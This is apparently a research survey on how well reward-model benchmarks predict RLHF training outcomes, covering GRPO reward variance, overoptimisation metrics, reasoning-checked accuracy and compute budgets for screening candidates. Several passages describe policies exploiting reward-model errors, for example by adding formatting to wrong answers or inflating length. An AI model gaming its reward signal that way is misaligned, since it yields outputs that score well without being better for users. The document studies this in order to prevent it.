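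The division also amplifies errors in the scores. Suppose both models' scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a group split evenly between poor and fair responses, the real difference accounts for 4% of the variance in model A's scores and 99% in model B's. GRPO gives the group the same total weight under either model, so with model A the policy learns mostly from errors. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

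*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with a learned reward model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy. Without the division, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. The division made little difference in mathematics, where rewards were exactly right or wrong. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division for mathematical training, finding that it works like an adaptive step size, with larger steps on prompts where the objective curves less. The benefits were greatest in the middle of training. The two papers' findings are compatible if the division is safe for exact rewards but risky for learned ones.

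Razin and colleagues also ran their public reward models with GRPO on the three smaller policies. For Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B had clearly done best with RLOO but had the lowest average with GRPO, though the four reward models' GRPO averages were too close to rank reliably. For each of the other two policies, the same reward model came first with both algorithms. The best choice of reward model may therefore depend on the algorithm as well as the policy.

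### Ways to raise the variance

A developer can try to speed up learning by changing the policy, the reward model or the scores. Supervised fine-tuning changes the policy, and Razin, Zhou and colleagues found that it reduces the number of prompts on which all the likely responses get about the same reward. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them. For the reward model, the 2025 paper suggests, but doesn't test, training for larger gaps between chosen and rejected responses, or combining several reward models so that they are less likely to all give flat scores on the same prompt.

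*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRPOVI, a method that spreads out each group's scores as far as possible without changing their average or reversing their order. With limits of 0 and 1 and four equally likely responses, scores of 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40 become 1, 1, 0 and 0. In tests with a Pythia policy and two of the reward models above, the golden reward rose faster with GRPOVI than with ordinary GRPO over the same number of steps.

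Higher variance alone can't explain this improvement, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The new spacing between rewards must matter, since the method merges some responses' rewards and pulls others apart. The method would also turn a small scoring error near the middle into the largest possible difference in reward. The only measure of quality was ArmoRM, another reward model.

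### When a middling response gets in the way

High variance at the start doesn't guarantee fast progress later. If the policy in the three-response example trained directly on the true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, its quality would rise by 0.2 in about 8 units of time, far sooner than with model A. But it would need around 80,000 units to settle on the excellent response, compared with 1,000 with model A. The fair response is common and better than average, so it gains nearly all the probability, and the probability of the excellent response falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 35,000 before it starts to rise. Model A avoids most of this delay because it gives the fair response almost no reward.

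Shang and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2025 paper, prove that a mediocre response can stall training for an arbitrarily long time in a simplified class of policies. Scoring such a response too low can therefore help. Other errors are harmless, such as a wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes, or a wrong score that stays below the policy's average. The team also found that, for the same reason, rewarding partly correct answers in tasks with checkable answers can hold a policy back if it is much more likely to produce those than fully correct ones.

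## Which measurements predict training outcomes better than accuracy?

Accuracy weights every misranked pair equally and covers only the responses that a benchmark's developers selected. Wen and colleagues call for more sophisticated measurements, and several teams have proposed some. The highest reported correlation with training outcomes is 0.963, for a score that assesses whether a reward model's reasons are sound as well as its verdicts. But that correlation is based on seven policies, and most of the score's advantage over accuracy comes from one of them. The tests of other proposals with PPO used 6 to 14 reward models each.

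### One winner against several losers

The smallest change is to keep accuracy as the measure and make each item harder. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) has more than 18,000 preference pairs, built from real users' prompts in 49 scenarios. The pairs use responses that 14 language models wrote and GPT-4 rated on a five-point scale. *RMB* also has best-of-N lists, each with one winner and at least two losers. The reward model has to prefer the winner to every loser, as in RewardBench 2.

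Best-of-N sampling fails when one bad response outscores all the good ones, and a list exposes this kind of error. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a judge, and InternLM2-20B-Reward got almost the same share of harmlessness pairs right (66% and 67%), but Gemini passed only 30% of the lists, while InternLM2 passed 50%.

Zhou and colleagues tested RMB by using reward models for best-of-N sampling on external alignment tests. RMB scores correlated more closely with the results than RewardBench scores did, and RMB's list scores correlated more closely than its pair scores. The test trained no policy and used best-of-N sampling, which the lists imitate, so it provides no evidence about PPO. The benchmark's labels are also GPT-4's judgments, and human annotators agreed with about three-quarters of them in a sample of 200 pairs.

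### How far the picks fall short

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured overoptimisation directly, on the policy's own responses to mathematics problems.

1. The policy writes 1,024 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH500, a standard test.
2. The reward model picks the answer it scores highest. The team fits Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve to the true quality of the picks as the number of answers grows.
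3. They fit a second curve for picks made with the golden reward, which here is either the correctness of the answer or the score of a strong reward model.
4. The degree of overoptimisation, γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the golden one:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here *f* is the golden curve, *g* is the reward model's curve, *x* is the distance from the starting policy and *k* is the largest distance tested. If the area under the golden curve is 4 and the area between the curves is 1, γ is 0.25. A reward model that picks as well as the golden reward has a γ of 0.

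The team calculated γ for 14 public reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and Llama 3 8B Instruct as policies. γ explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results (r² above 0.7). It also tracked best-of-64 results closely, but on MATH500 that is nearly guaranteed, because best-of-64 is one point on the curve that γ summarises. The PPO results and the best-of-64 results on 390 problems from China's college entrance exam are more demanding tests.

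A reward model must score more than 500,000 answers to produce one value of γ. Kim and colleagues therefore compared 16 designs for a small benchmark, looking for one that would give the same information. The table shows how much of the variation in γ some of these designs explained, with the mathematics model as the policy and correctness as the golden reward.

| Chosen response | Rejected responses | Rule for scoring | r² with γ |
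|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | One from an early GPT-4 without RLHF | Ordinary accuracy | 0.032 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | The same | Ordinary accuracy | 0.179 |
| Rewritten solution | One from a randomly chosen model | Ordinary accuracy | 0.820 |
| Rewritten solution | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | Must beat all three | 0.214 |
| Rewritten solution | Three from random models | Must beat all three | 0.915 |
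| Three from random models | Three from random models | All chosen must beat all rejected | 0.943 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Average over the nine pairs | 0.892 |

The first row reflects the design of RewardBench's mathematics items. The human solutions average 219 tokens and skip steps, while those from the unaligned GPT-4 are wordy, so a reward model can tell them apart without checking the mathematics. When the responses look alike and come from several models, ordinary accuracy on single pairs explains 82% of the variation. For these mathematics items, the choice of responses mattered far more than the use of accuracy. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, which introduced the RewardMATH benchmark, also reports that comparing one correct solution with many wrong ones tracks the results of optimisation well, while RewardBench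 tracks them only weakly.

The design that best matched γ was not the best predictor of PPO results. The best predictor had an r² above 0.83 with those results, while a design with an r² near 0.9 with γ had an r² of only 0.74 with them. Kim and colleagues interpret this as an instance of Goodhart's law and advise against building benchmarks to match γ as closely as possible. They also suggest that averaging over pairs suits PPO better than the all-or-nothing rule, because PPO depends more on a steady signal than on a perfect ranking. Both ideas are plausible, but the evidence is weak. An r² of 0.83 means a correlation of 0.91, and with 14 reward models the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 0.97, which includes the other design's correlation of 0.86.

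The team also tested their design on code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. In both areas, the design predicted the sampling results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the safety results. The team did not test PPO in these areas.

### Right for the right reasons

With a generative reward model, a benchmark can check the written reasoning as well as the verdict. *R-Align* defines three measurements for this purpose:

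- **Label accuracy:** ordinary accuracy, based on the verdicts alone.
- **Spurious correctness (S-Corr):** among the correct verdicts, the share with an unsound reason.
- **F-Score:** the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reason are correct. It equals label accuracy × (1 − S-Corr).

In the invented example below, two reward models judge the same five pairs.

| What makes the rejected response worse | Reward model A | Reward model B |
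|---|---|---|
| A wrong date | Correct, cites the date | Correct, cites the other response's bullet points |
| A bug in the code | Correct, cites the bug | Correct, cites the bug |
| It ignores a word limit | Correct, cites the limit | Correct, cites clearer headings |
| An arithmetic slip | Correct, cites a friendlier tone | Correct, cites more detail |
| A rude tone | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict |
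| **Label accuracy** | 4/5 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% |
| **S-Corr** | 1/4 = 25% | 3/4 = 75% |
| **F-Score** | 3/5 = 60% | 1/5 = 20% |

The models have the same accuracy because the better responses in this small benchmark also happen to be the ones with bullet points and headings. During training, the policy can learn to add bullet points to an answer with a wrong date. Model B would probably give that answer a high score, while model A would be more likely to lower the score because of the date.

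Checking the reasons takes another language model, in this case Gemini 3 Pro. It wrote a reference explanation for each pair, using the human reviewers' comments where the dataset included them and otherwise the label alone. It then picked out the decisive factors in the reference and checked whether the reward model had named them. On 53 cases that people also checked, its verdicts matched theirs well (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). But Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest S-Corr of all the models tested, so the F-Score may favour reward models that reason as Gemini does. The F-Score also can't be calculated for a reward model that outputs only a number.

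The paper opens with two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that scored within a point of each other on HelpSteer3 (a set of human preference comparisons), RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes. When the team used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO, the reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got worse on the tests while the other kept improving. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

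The team trained further policies with Qwen3-8B as the reward model and with four reward models of their own. They measured each policy's average on eight tests of mathematics, science, code, instruction following and chat. The paper's list of final scores leaves out the RRM-32B policy. Assuming an average of about 54.8 for that policy reproduces five of the six published correlations, which indicates that the correlations cover seven policies. (For the sixth, the F-Score on RewardBench 2, the listed scores give 0.89 instead of 0.92.) The last two columns are new calculations without RRM-32B.

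| Benchmark | Label accuracy, all seven | F-Score, all seven | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | F-Score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

On HelpSteer3, removing RRM-32B shrinks the gap between the F-Score's and accuracy's correlations with training outcomes from 0.58 to 0.09, and accuracy also predicted the outcome fairly well among the remaining six reward models. The F-Score ranked RRM-32B last of the seven on all three benchmarks, and accuracy didn't. Identifying a reward model that will ruin a run may be the most useful thing a benchmark can do, but one case doesn't establish how often the F-Score would identify others. Even with all seven models, the 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99 for the F-Score's correlation of 0.947, and from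 −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy's correlation of 0.366.

An experiment in the same paper provides better evidence that the reasons matter. The team trained reward models of two sizes, rewarding either all correct verdicts or only those with sound reasons. At 8 billion parameters, the two versions differed by 0.2 points in accuracy on HelpSteer3, but the policy trained with the version that required sound reasons averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6 for the other policy. At 14 billion parameters, the averages were 61.7 and 59.4. These gains of 2.1 and 2.3 points are promising because they are larger than the differences between matched runs by Malik and colleagues, but the tests differ and the results need repeating.

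The choice of tests also matters. The best policy averaged 7.8 points more than the untrained Qwen3-8B, but the whole gain came from three tests of chat ability. Its scores on the other five tests, which cover mathematics, science, code and instruction following, all fell slightly.

### Typos, links and translations

A reward model might rank clean benchmark pairs correctly but rank them less accurately when a prompt contains typos or a response is in another language. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by altering the pairs in RM-Bench in ten ways. Five alter the prompt, for example with typos or an irrelevant web link, and five alter the responses, for example with synonyms, Markdown or translation.

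They use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the gap between two scores into a confidence that the chosen response is better, and record how much that confidence drops when they alter a pair. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, so an average drop of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives an effect size of 0.40. To rule out chance, they compare the result with those they get by randomly flipping the signs of the drops, and correct for running ten tests. Unlike accuracy, this measurement can detect when a reward model still ranks a pair correctly but with much lower confidence.

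Of 26 reward models, 22 had at least one statistically significant drop on chat prompts. Synonyms and translation hurt performance the most. Drops were smaller and less common in mathematics and code.

To test whether these risks affect training, the team chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models. They used each one to train two Llama 3 8B policies by PPO, one on clean prompts and one on altered prompts with altered responses. GPT-5, instructed to ignore style, then compared the two policies' answers. The policy from altered training won less often when the reward model's risk was higher (Spearman correlation −0.881).

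Choosing reward models from the two extremes inflates the correlation in this result. If every low-risk model beat every high-risk one and the order within each group were random, the expected correlation would still be −0.76. The experiment also compares each policy only with the other policy trained using the same reward model. A poor reward model that produced two equally bad policies would get a good result, so the experiment measures how well training withstands the alterations, not how good the policy is. Finally, the PPO prompts came from RM-Bench's chat section, which the audit also used.

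*reWordBench* (2025) tested robustness more directly by training one reward model to be less sensitive to changes in wording and comparing it with a standard one. With Llama 3 70B Instruct as the judge, the robust model led to better responses in every setting tested, both in best-of-64 sampling and after fine-tuning a policy on the selected responses. This supports the idea that robustness helps, but the comparison involves no reinforcement learning. It also covers only two kinds of reward model, so it can't show how well a robustness score would rank a larger set of candidates.

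### One user's preferences

Another possibility is that accuracy is a reasonable measurement, but most benchmarks define the better response too generally. *Personalized RewardBench* uses 2,830 pairs of responses based on what individual users said they wanted. Gemini 3 Flash was given the user's criteria to write the chosen response and told to avoid them in the rejected one. Human raters scored both responses highly for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. On the user's criteria, the chosen responses averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

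The benchmark's modest Spearman correlations with downstream results come from six reward models and a policy with only 0.5 billion parameters. A larger Qwen model scored the policy's answers from 0 to 1 against the users' criteria, and the untrained policy averaged 0.14.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
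| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The last row is the main reason the correlation is weak. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward was barely better than guessing on the benchmark, yet it trained a policy almost as good as the best. Without it, the correlation with PPO results would be 0.90 instead of 0.37, but nothing about that reward model justifies leaving it out.

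The paper also reports NDCG, a ranking measure that gives most of its weight to the top places. For PPO, the paper's benchmark scores 0.93, compared with 0.66 and 0.70 for two rival benchmarks. Most of the 0.93 comes from ranking InternLM2-7B-Reward first. NDCG would still be 0.90 with that model first and the other five in the reverse of their true order.

The competing measures were also at a disadvantage because the policies answered the benchmark's own questions, and the judge scored them on the same criteria that had separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The researchers argue that the ranking is reliable because about 1,000 pairs support each accuracy figure in each subject area. That makes the accuracies precise, but it doesn't make up for having only six reward models. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, and two of the six policies ended up clearly worse than the untrained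 one, so the results may reflect unstable training as much as the quality of the reward models.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

| Metric | Policies trained | Algorithm | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N lists, Zhou and colleagues | None | Best-of-N | Outside alignment tests | Positive, stronger than for RewardBench |
| Degree of overoptimisation γ, Kim and colleagues | Up to 14 per starting policy | PPO | Mathematics problems | r² above 0.7 |
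| F-Score, *R-Align* | 7 | PPO | Average of eight tests | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Label accuracy, *R-Align* | 7 | PPO | Average of eight tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Risk under altered inputs, Zang and colleagues | 20, in 10 pairs | PPO | Win rate against a twin trained on clean data | −0.88 (Spearman) |
| Accuracy on personal criteria, *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | PPO | Judge's score on the same criteria | 0.37 (Spearman) |
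| Accuracy on personal criteria, *Personalized RewardBench* | None | Best-of-16 | Judge's score on the same criteria | 0.26 (Spearman) |

The correlations in the last column can't be used to rank the metrics, because the studies differ in their reward models, policies and outcomes, and each team tested its own proposal. The low figure for personal criteria may only mean that the researchers included an awkward reward model. The choice of extreme cases partly explains the high figure for risk under altered inputs.

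To compare the metrics fairly, researchers would calculate every metric, including plain accuracy, on the same set of reward models and test each metric against the same trained policies. They would choose reward models from several lineages before seeing any metric's scores. They would train with the same PPO prompts, KL penalty and tuning effort for each reward model, using repeated seeds and more than one starting policy. The final tests would use prompts and a judge that none of the benchmarks use. Since a single reward model has changed the result in several of these experiments, they would also report each correlation without the most extreme reward model.

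The number of reward models matters too. If one metric's true correlation with the outcome is 0.9 and another's is 0.4, it takes about 18 reward models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Telling 0.9 from 0.7 takes about 46. (These figures treat the two correlations as independent. Testing both metrics on the same policies could reduce the number.)

Researchers can check a new metric against policies that another team has already trained. The nine policies from the PPE experiment allow this for two of the proposed metrics, the number of significant drops in the audit by Zang and colleagues and the overall score on RMB. Six of the nine reward models appear in the audit. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had no significant drops on chat prompts, yet its policy finished slightly below the untrained model. InternLM2-7B-Reward had significant drops in seven of ten tests, yet its policy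 had the highest Arena Score of the six. The correlation between the number of significant drops and the Arena Score is +0.29, though a measure of risk should correlate negatively. For the five reward models that also appear on the RMB leaderboard, the correlation between RMB's overall score and the Arena Score is 0.42. Neither metric did nearly as well here as its own paper might lead a reader to expect, but samples of five and six are too small to refute either one, and these policies were trained with DPO on ordinary prompts.

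## How much compute does a benchmark save, and when is a training run still needed?

A benchmark saves the most compute when a team uses it to screen candidate reward models, scoring all of them and then training policies with only the few that score highest. With 100 candidates, this cuts compute use by about 88%. The loss in quality depends on how closely benchmark scores track training outcomes among those candidates.

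### Two plans for 100 candidates

Suppose a team trains 100 reward models with 8 billion parameters each, using different data and settings, and wants to find the one that produces the best policy. The GPU-hours below are based on the compute figures that Malik and colleagues report.

| | PPO with all 100 | PPO with the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Training the reward models (64 each) | 6,400 | 6,400 |
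| Running the benchmark (0.19 each) | 0 | 19 |
| PPO (768 each) | 76,800 | 3,840 |
| Total | 83,200 | 10,259 |

If the 100 reward models were public ones that cost nothing to train, the saving would be 95%.

In the second plan, training the candidates takes 62% of the remaining compute, so that is the next place to save. Training each one on less data is risky, because Malik and colleagues found that using only part of either preference dataset lowered scores. Stopping after fewer epochs is safer. In one of their sweeps, a reward model scored 60.0 after one epoch, 63.5 after two and 61.9 after three. With a higher learning rate, the score fell with every epoch, from 55.6 to 52.9 to 49.8. Running a benchmark after each epoch takes 0.19 GPU-hours and can save the 64 GPU-hours that the next epoch would take. However, the lower scores in this sweep didn't hurt the policies trained with PPO.

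### The price of a wrong pick

Assume that benchmark scores and the quality of the resulting policies are jointly normal with correlation *r*, and measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is 2.51 standard deviations above average, on average. Only a fraction *r* of a candidate's lead on the benchmark carries over to the policy, so

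$$\text{expected gain from the top scorer} = 2.51\,r$$

The last column of the next table shows the result if the team runs PPO with the top five reward models and keeps the best policy, assuming each PPO run measures a reward model's quality without error.

| *r* | Where a similar figure comes from | Top scorer | Best of the top five after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A perfect benchmark | 2.5 | 2.5 |
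| 0.77 | PPE and people's votes | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.37 | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 and PPO, in *R-Align* | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | RewardBench 2 and PPO, without the worst reward model | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | No relation | 0 | 1.2 |
| −0.72 | RewardBench 2 and PPO, without the three weakened models | −1.8 | −0.6 |

At *r* = 0.77, the screen gives up about 0.1 standard deviations compared with running PPO on everything, and saves 73,000 GPU-hours. At 0.2 it gives up a full standard deviation, but the five PPO runs still recover most of what the benchmark missed. With a negative correlation, the team would do better to pick five candidates at random. (The −0.72 came from two different kinds of reward model, so the normal assumption fits it badly, and the last row only indicates the direction.)

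Whether a gain of one standard deviation is worth the compute depends on how much the candidates differ. The nine policies in the PPE experiment had a standard deviation of 17 Arena points, so a gain of 1.9 standard deviations is about 33 points, or a 55% win rate against an average candidate's policy. For the nine strong same-lineage reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiment, the standard deviation was only 0.4 points on the test average. Even a perfect choice among 100 reward models like these would gain about one point, and repeated runs differed by that much by chance, so using a bad screen or none would lose almost nothing.

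The formula also shows that adding more candidates helps little. Cutting the number of candidates from 100 to 50 saves 3,200 GPU-hours of reward-model training. It lowers the expected maximum from 2.51 to 2.25, which at *r* = 0.77 means a loss of 0.2 standard deviations.

### Which correlation to use

A published correlation usually covers a wide range of reward models, some of them poor. A team choosing among good ones needs the correlation within that narrower group, which is normally lower. If *u* is the standard deviation of the benchmark scores on the shortlist divided by their standard deviation among all the candidates, the correlation on the shortlist is

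$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

In the top half of a normal distribution, *u* is 0.60, and a correlation of 0.77 falls to 0.59. Among the top 5%, *u* is 0.37 and the correlation falls to 0.41. A benchmark can therefore be good at finding the top five but poor at ranking them, which is why the second plan uses its PPO runs on those five. The correlation falls further when the wide group includes a few very bad models, as the RewardBench 2 results showed.

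The estimate is also unreliable when it comes from only a few reward models. If the PPO correlations in *Personalized RewardBench* are accurate, a team that picks the top scorer of 100 reward models would gain 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9 standard deviations, depending on which of the three benchmarks it uses. But the paper tested so few reward models that these differences could be chance.

Measuring *r* requires the training runs that the benchmark is meant to replace. A team with 100 candidates would save more compute in a single screening than the whole RewardBench 2 project used, and every other user of the benchmark could use the validation results without repeating the runs. A team with five candidates can save at most four PPO runs, or 3,072 GPU-hours, so it could never justify such a study for its own use. It has to rely on published results, which may come from a different policy or algorithm.

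Teams could share this work by publishing the benchmark scores and PPO results of their finalists. Finalists would cover only the top of the score range, so it would help to also run PPO with one mid-scoring candidate.

### Best-of-N sampling on the actual policy

After a benchmark, the step that takes the least compute is to replace the benchmark's stored responses with responses from the policy the team is going to train. The policy generates 16 responses to each of perhaps 1,000 planned training prompts. Every candidate reward model scores the same 16,000 responses, and the team compares the quality of the responses each model scores highest.

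Sampling and grading each happen only once, because all the candidates choose from the same responses. Sampling would take at most about 33 GPU-hours, based on the OpenRLHF timings, in which a complete PPO step took 2.1 GPU-hours per 1,024 prompts. Scoring would take an 8-billion-parameter reward model about 18 minutes, judging by the time it needs for the 7,000 or more responses in RewardBench 2.

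In the RewardBench 2 results, among the eleven reward models that came from the policy's own lineage and were not deliberately weakened, best-of-16 results had a correlation of 0.40 with PPO results, while benchmark scores had a correlation of −0.45. (Both are new calculations from the listed scores.) Best-of-16 sampling showed that the benchmark had overrated the two reward models trained only on Skywork data. With only eleven models, the interval around 0.40 runs from −0.26 to 0.81, and adding the three Llama-based reward models changes the correlation from 0.40 to −0.54. The quality of the selected responses also can't reveal flat reward scores, or errors that appear once training has changed the policy.

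The same samples can also forecast how the policy will change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, consider a team that wants to replace or modify the reward model it already uses. The team scores the policy's responses with the old and the new version. For any feature *f* of a response, such as its length, the predicted change is

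$$\Delta f \approx \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\; r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

The covariance is over responses to the same prompt, and κ reflects how far training moves the policy. If longer responses to a prompt gain more from the switch than shorter ones, the covariance is positive and the policy's answers should grow longer.

To test this, the team trained each of six 1.7-billion-parameter policies with nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs. One reward model was a control, and the other eight gave more or less reward than the control for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. The team fixed every forecast before the runs, using 16 responses to each of 200 prompts. In two of the eight cases, answers grew until many hit the length limit, and the team excluded those cases. In the other six, the forecasts for all six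 starting policies agreed on the direction of 20 changes, and all 20 were correct. The forecasts explained 82% of the change in headings, list markers and length after 200 steps.

A simpler forecast, based on how much the score drops when someone deletes a feature from a response, explained 50%. The two forecasts differed mostly on length, where the simpler one explained 7% and the covariance 84%. When the team switched to reward models trained on more data or from a different base model, the covariance explained 66% of the change without refitting.

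The test covers one small policy and features that a program can count. Predicting quality is harder because each sample first needs a trustworthy quality score.

### A DPO run

DPO trains a policy with each candidate's preferences. Frick and colleagues don't report how much compute their nine DPO runs used. Judging from the RewardBench 2 figures, each candidate would take roughly 5 GPU-hours, about half for scoring and half for training. Sampling the starting policy's responses would take up to about 260 more GPU-hours, shared by all the candidates. Testing the finished policies may well take more compute than training them.

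A DPO run can show whether a candidate reward model's preferences improve the policy on tests the developer cares about, and people can vote on the results. In the PPE experiment, this method showed that four reward models failed to improve the policy despite doing well on RewardBench.

It is unknown whether DPO would rank reward models in the same order as PPO. Neither Frick and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues trained policies with both methods using the same reward models. The rankings could differ because DPO on stored responses gives the policy less opportunity than PPO does to exploit a reward model's errors.

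### A smaller policy

The compute PPO needs falls at least in proportion to the policy's size, so a 1-billion-parameter policy might need about 100 GPU-hours instead of 768. The saving is smaller if the reward model stays at 8 billion parameters, because scoring takes as much compute as before.

The experiment by Razin and colleagues with four public reward models and six policies can be used to check this shortcut. The policies form three pairs, each with a small and a larger member of the same family. The reward model that did best with the small policy also did best with the larger one in only one pair. In the other two, a developer who chose the reward model by its results with the small policy would have lost 16% of the best available gain with Pythia and 9% with Llama. These losses are modest, and some of the differences between reward models were within the variation between runs.

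Larger policies may also exploit a reward model sooner, as the largest policy seemed to do when Raychev and colleagues tested reasoning judges. Training a small policy can therefore reveal that a reward model is bad, but a stronger policy may still exploit a reward model that passes this test.

### A shortened run

Stopping PPO after 30 of 200 steps cuts compute by 85%, to about 115 GPU-hours, but Wang and colleagues show that this can mislead. They measured the gap between the original reward model's score and a golden reward from two stronger reward models. A good edit to the reward model should shrink that gap. Around step 25, the ranking of six edited reward models was nearly the reverse of the ranking at step 200 (a Spearman correlation of −0.77). The early ranking matched the one predicted from their samples, so the low-compute forecast failed in the same way as the short run. Repeating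 the experiment with equalised score spreads, and again with GRPO, gave similar reversals.

Policies moved furthest from their starting point after edits that reduced the reward for headings, and the late rise in the gap tracked that distance. The team noticed this pattern only after seeing the results. In a later test of it, policies again moved further after a cut in reward than after an increase, but the golden reward did not fall to match. When the team tested three real upgrades instead of edited models, their order at step 30 still held at step 200, though chance alone would preserve the order of three upgrades one time in six.

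A test run has to be longer when the KL penalty is weaker. After a change in reward, the policy's use of formatting approached its new level with a time constant of 42 steps at the weakest penalty tested and 17 at the strongest. A 30-step run would therefore show 51% of the eventual change at the weakest penalty and 83% at the strongest. Short runs also favour reward models with high reward variance, which raise quality quickly but may level off sooner.

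Training reward is a poor basis for comparing runs. *CircuitLens* (2026) compared ways of selecting training problems for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Across all runs, the correlation between training reward and accuracy on later tests was −0.18. The method with the lowest reward, 0.265, led to the best score on the school-mathematics test GSM8K. The runs trained on different problems, so a low reward may mean only that the problems were harder. Comparing rewards is even less informative when the runs use different reward models, because the models' scores have no common scale.

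### Extending the early curve

A team can also fit a curve to the start of a run and extrapolate it, which adds no GPU time. The evidence comes from training on mathematical reasoning with checkable answers. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 30% of training steps, and the curve closely matched the remaining 70%.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics stayed fairly close to a curve that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. The run on mathematics and code levelled off, and the same kind of curve increasingly overestimated its results. Scores on single benchmarks were less predictable than their average. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026)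 explains that such prediction is difficult because the ceiling of an S-shaped curve can't be estimated reliably until the run comes close to it.

RLHF adds a further problem. True quality can peak and then fall, and early measurements can look almost the same for two reward models with very different peaks. For example, under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, two reward models with α = 1 and β values of 0.25 and 0.30 would have gains of 1.65 and 1.58 at a distance of 2 from the starting policy. That 4% difference would be hard to detect in noisy test results, but the first model's gain peaks at 5.0 and the second's at 3.1.

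### How recent projects chose

In the Rufus-Air recipe of September 2026, Chang and colleagues chose Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model, so that others could reproduce the work without new human labels. The policy's win rates rose even though the reward model comes from the Qwen family and the policy from the GLM family. They don't report training with any other reward model, so their results don't show whether a GLM-based one would have worked better.

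They experimented with the prompts instead. They considered three public datasets and first scored the chosen and rejected responses in each with the reward model. Training went badly on the varied prompts from HelpSteer3, even though that dataset had the largest average gap between chosen and rejected scores, which could suggest that the reward model was most reliable there. They settled on about 76,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, an older dataset with much shorter answers, after removing examples with missing or degenerate responses. They also subtracted a penalty from the scores of overlong answers.

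During the final run, the team checked the reward on prompts from Arena-Hard v2 every five steps, and it released the policy from iteration 29. This check can show whether gains extend to prompts outside the training set, but not whether they are real, because the scores come from the same reward model and include any errors it makes. Win rates from a language-model judge are better evidence, though they also use Arena-Hard v2. On creative writing, the finished model still won less often than the official GLM-4.5-Air (53.0% against 60.3%), and the team notes that it had not tried a reward model tuned for style.

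NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes the more compute-intensive approach, using reward models of several sizes to train a 7-billion-parameter policy and comparing the results. RewardBench scores tracked quality overall, but a higher score did not always mean a better result on Arena-Hard. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, led to the best Arena-Hard scores adjusted for length and formatting. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. The choice of reward model also affected skills that the RLHF stage didn't target. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition was about 3% higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest, while code results differed by less than 1%.

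### Faults that appear only in training

RM-Bench can show that a reward model favours elaborate answers, but not how far a policy will exploit that preference. In the two cases that Wang and colleagues left out, the edited reward models gave higher scores for closing summaries and lower scores for headings. Neither edit targeted length, yet 48% and 30% of the policies' responses reached the length limit.

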